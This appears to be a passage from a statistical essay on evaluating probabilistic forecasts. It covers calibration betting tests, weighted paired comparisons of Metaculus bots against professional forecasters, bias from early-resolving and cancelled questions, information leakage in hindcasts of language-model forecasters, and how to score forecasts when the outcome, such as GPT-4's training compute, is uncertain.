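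If the forecasts are half as wide as they should be and the sceptic knows this, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.81 per forecast, which equals the expected log score penalty for the same fault. At this rate, the stake reaches 20 after about four independent outcomes. A real evaluator has to learn the fault from the data. Arnold and colleagues fit a flexible curve to the earlier PITs and use it as the next bet, but their software places no bets on the first ten outcomes. With one PIT per series, that would leave three outcomes in the benchmark record to bet on. The software also skips PITs of exactly 0 or 1, which would exclude five questions in Prieto's rounded figures, including the two large misses on graphics cards.

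For a horizon of h steps, the sceptic runs h separate bets, each on every h-th forecast, and the evaluator averages the stakes. If the evaluator can stop at any time, this average must reach a higher threshold. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives the threshold as e × ln(h)/α, where e is about 2.718 and α is the significance level. At the 5% level, monthly forecasts with a one-year horizon (h = 12) need an average stake of 135 instead of 20.

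Arnold and colleagues also cover forecasts that consist only of quantiles, for which the evaluator knows only a lower and an upper limit on each PIT. The test rejects calibration only if the lower limits are systematically too high or the upper limits too low.

### Comparing two forecasters

If two forecasters answered the same questions, deciding which is better usually takes less data than showing that either is calibrated. A surprising outcome worsens both scores, so subtracting one score from the other on each question removes much of that shared noise. The evaluator can then run a t-test on the differences, using their mean divided by its standard error as the test statistic.

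The differences can still be correlated across questions, so Metaculus proposes giving related questions less weight. A repeated question counts as half a question the second time and a third the third time. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed each of several thresholds, each question has a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1).

Three such questions count as 1.5 in total, and 64 count as about six. The standard error uses the sum of the weights as the sample size. Metaculus admits that the weights are partly subjective and don't reflect the full pattern of correlations. In one tournament, the weights moved a bot with more than 100 scored questions from 18th place to 36th.

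Under the rule for repeated questions, Prieto's 32 benchmark questions count as 21.3. Spreading each series' weight evenly over its questions gives a mean PIT of 0.62, about 2.0 standard errors above 0.5. Giving the June 2021 questions full weight as the "first" ones would raise the mean to 0.66, because forecasters underestimated progress most in that round. An even split is fairer because all three rounds closed between September 2020 and April 2021, so there is little reason to treat any one of them as the original.

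Metaculus uses paired comparisons to test teams of bots against a team of ten professional forecasters. Metaculus reports that in the spring 2026 tournament, the bots' average head-to-head score on 99 questions was −1.25, where a negative score means the professionals did better. The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies that the difference on a single question had a standard deviation of about 18. If the true gap were 1.25 points, an evaluator would need about 1,650 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting it.

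The professionals also had the better score on 64% of the questions. If each side were equally likely to win any question, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The average scores were close because the bots often won by larger margins, so the side that wins more questions can still have the lower average score. On the 21 numeric questions the bots led by 3.47 points, but Metaculus gave no interval because the sample was small and the scores weren't normally distributed.

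Trends across tournaments are uncertain for the same reason. The bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in four successive tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and the 95% intervals reported by Metaculus extended roughly 9 to 11 points on each side. A constant true score of −15 would fit all four results. The later improvement to −1.25 is too large to fit a constant score of −15. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found the summer score of −0.26 to be indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935) and from the spring score (p = 0.784).

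Comparing many forecasters creates another problem, because some will look good by luck. *The copier line* examines 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting systems, and finds that 442 scored worse than the market price they were shown. If all 527 were as good as the market, about 26 would still appear to beat it at the 5% significance level. Metaculus avoids this problem in its tournaments by using questions that the professionals didn't answer to choose the bot team, then comparing the team with the professionals once, on the questions that both answered.

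### Questions that resolve early

A question about when something will happen resolves early only if the event happens early. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions on whether various events will occur within ten years, each with a true probability of 20% spread evenly over the period. After one year, about two events have occurred and no question has resolved no. On those two questions, a forecaster who always said 50% has an average log score of 0.69 (lower is better), while one who correctly said 20% has 1.61. After ten years, about 80 questions have resolved no, and the forecaster who said 20% is ahead, with an average of 0.50 against 0.69.

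The same selection lowers the PITs of date forecasts. If an event has happened by today's date T, its PIT can't exceed F(T), the probability the forecast gave to the event happening by T. Suppose 40 correct forecasts each gave their event a 30% chance of happening by now. About 12 questions will have resolved, with PITs spread evenly between 0 and 0.30. Their mean will be about 0.15, more than four standard errors below 0.5. An evaluator who ignored the other 28 questions would conclude that events were arriving much sooner than forecast.

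Dividing each PIT by F(T) solves the problem for the resolved questions. If the forecasts are correct, then

P(F(Y) ≤ p | Y ≤ T) = p / F(T) for p up to F(T),

so the rescaled values are uniform between 0 and 1. The evaluator must also compare the number of resolved questions with the sum of the forecasts' values of F(T), because rescaling removes any evidence that too many events occurred. This is the same division into occurrence and severity that tail calibration uses. For tournament rankings, Metaculus recommends leaving a question out until its scheduled resolution date, even if the answer is already known.

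Cancelled questions can also bias a forecasting record. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high, but OpenAI removed the category, so the question had no result. One such case does little harm, but if question writers often cancel questions because progress has made a test obsolete, the record will leave out some of the largest surprises.

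### Hindcasts that contain the future

An evaluator can test a method on hundreds of past dates in an afternoon, but these hindcasts may not make up for the shortage of outcomes, because information from after the forecast date can leak into the forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this leakage happens when researchers test language models.

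The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Suppose someone in 2021 had asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An evaluator who used the question in 2025 could know the answer only if it was "no", since she would have turned 100 in 2026. A model that knew the date of the test could work out the answer without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found this problem in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set and at least 10% in another. If a model gets a perfect score on a tenth of the questions this way, its average Brier score falls by about a tenth.

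Questions that researchers generate from later news articles have a similar weakness. News articles cover events that occurred more than events that didn't, and few articles about a closed company provide material for a question about its revenue. In one data set of this kind, simple classifiers could answer yes-or-no questions with more than 80% accuracy by exploiting such biases. Qin and Andriushchenko also generated their numerical questions from news. Leakage would normally make a model's intervals look better than they are, so it probably doesn't explain the low coverage they found.

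Searches restricted by date also leak later information. A page listed as published on 14 January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. The order of results can reveal later events even when the dates are correct. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

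A model may also know about events after its stated knowledge cutoff. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. They can't rule out a guess, because the press had discussed the visit in October. They suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff or, more strictly, using only events after the model's release.

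Revised data can cause the same problem in simple trend models. In 2002, Enron, an American energy company, restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer show the original figures. Estimates of training compute also change as new information appears. A hindcast from 2022 should use the estimates available in 2022, including their errors, because a forecaster at the time would have had only those.

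Even without leakage, a large set of hindcast questions may contain few independent tests. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model forecasting the American politics of 2025 from 2023, when the presidential election looks like a coin toss. The model could pick a winner and base every other answer on that guess. Its score on hundreds of questions would then be either outstanding or terrible, with even odds, depending on whether the guess was right.

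### When the outcome itself is uncertain

Metaculus settled its question on the largest training run by February 2023 at 31,713 petaFLOPS-days, for a PIT of 0.29. OpenAI released GPT-4 the following month, so it had very probably finished the main training run by then. OpenAI hasn't published the amount of compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 231,000 petaFLOPS-days. On the lognormal curve fitted to the forecast's quartiles, that is 1.28 standard deviations above the median:

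(5.365 − 4.758) / 0.472 = 1.28, and Φ(1.28) = 0.90.

The right figure depends on whether the question meant the largest training run that existed or the largest that was publicly known. The first reading is better for judging how well people anticipated the growth of compute. Under that reading, the forecast was too low instead of too high, and the evidence that forecasters overestimated compute weakens further. With one mean per series and the earlier corrections, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 31% of the time instead of 11%.

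An evaluator who can't determine which outcome is correct can give each possible outcome a probability and average the scores, using those probabilities as weights. The table uses an illustrative 80% chance that GPT-4 is the right answer.

| Outcome in petaFLOPS-days | PIT | Log score | CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31,713 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.165 |
| 231,000 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.385 |
| Average, with 80% on 231,000 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.341 |

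The averaged score is still proper if the evaluator's probabilities are right on average and don't depend on the forecast. The evaluator should also use the same probabilities for every forecaster in a comparison.

Averaging PITs can be misleading. If an outcome could have a PIT of either 0.05 or 0.95, the average is 0.50, which suggests an outcome near the median even though both possible values are in the tails. For a histogram, the evaluator should split the outcome between bins according to the probability of each PIT. If the PIT has an 80% chance of being 0.90 and a 20% chance of being 0.29, then 0.8 of the outcome goes in the bin containing 0.90 and 0.2 in the bin containing 0.29. For a formal test, the evaluator can draw one outcome per question at random, run the test, and repeat this many times to see how much the result varies.

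The estimate for GPT-4 is itself uncertain. If its error is normal in base-10 logarithms with a standard deviation τ, the average PIT is

Φ[(m − μ) / √(σ² + τ²)],

where m is the logarithm of the estimate, and μ and σ are the forecast's mean and standard deviation. With τ at 0.2, a factor of about 1.6, the average PIT falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. The choice between the two readings of the question matters far more than the precision of the estimate.

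Measurement error can make good forecasts look too narrow. METR's 95% interval for the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.28 in base-10 logarithms. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 has a standard deviation of about 0.25. If an evaluator took perfectly calibrated forecasts of that width for the true time horizons of many models and scored them against measurements this noisy, the normal scores would have a variance of about 2.2 instead of 1, as if the forecasts were a third too narrow. Cotra's forecast avoids this problem because it is for the figure that METR reports rather than the true time horizon.

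Benchmark results can change after an evaluation is complete, as when Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%. On a benchmark of 361 tasks, such a score has a standard error of about 2.3 points from the choice of tasks, so the 6.3-point correction was larger than ordinary sampling noise. An 80% interval from 45% to 70% would have contained the first figure but not the second.

The RE-Bench result of 1.13 covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and it comes from Gemini 3 Pro because some newer models had not been tested. If the average on the two missing tasks were between 0.8 and 1.5, the full score would lie between 1.04 and 1.24. The median forecast was 1.1, so the evaluator can't tell whether it was too high or too low.

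Forecasters may also read the same question differently. The AI Digest survey asked for annualized revenue at the end of 2025, not revenue for the whole year. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant annualized revenue, two the full year, and 22 were too vague to classify. Epoch AI doubts that this confusion explains much of the miss, because the survey gave the starting figure in annualized terms. Someone who multiplied that figure by an expected growth rate would have reached the same forecast under either reading.
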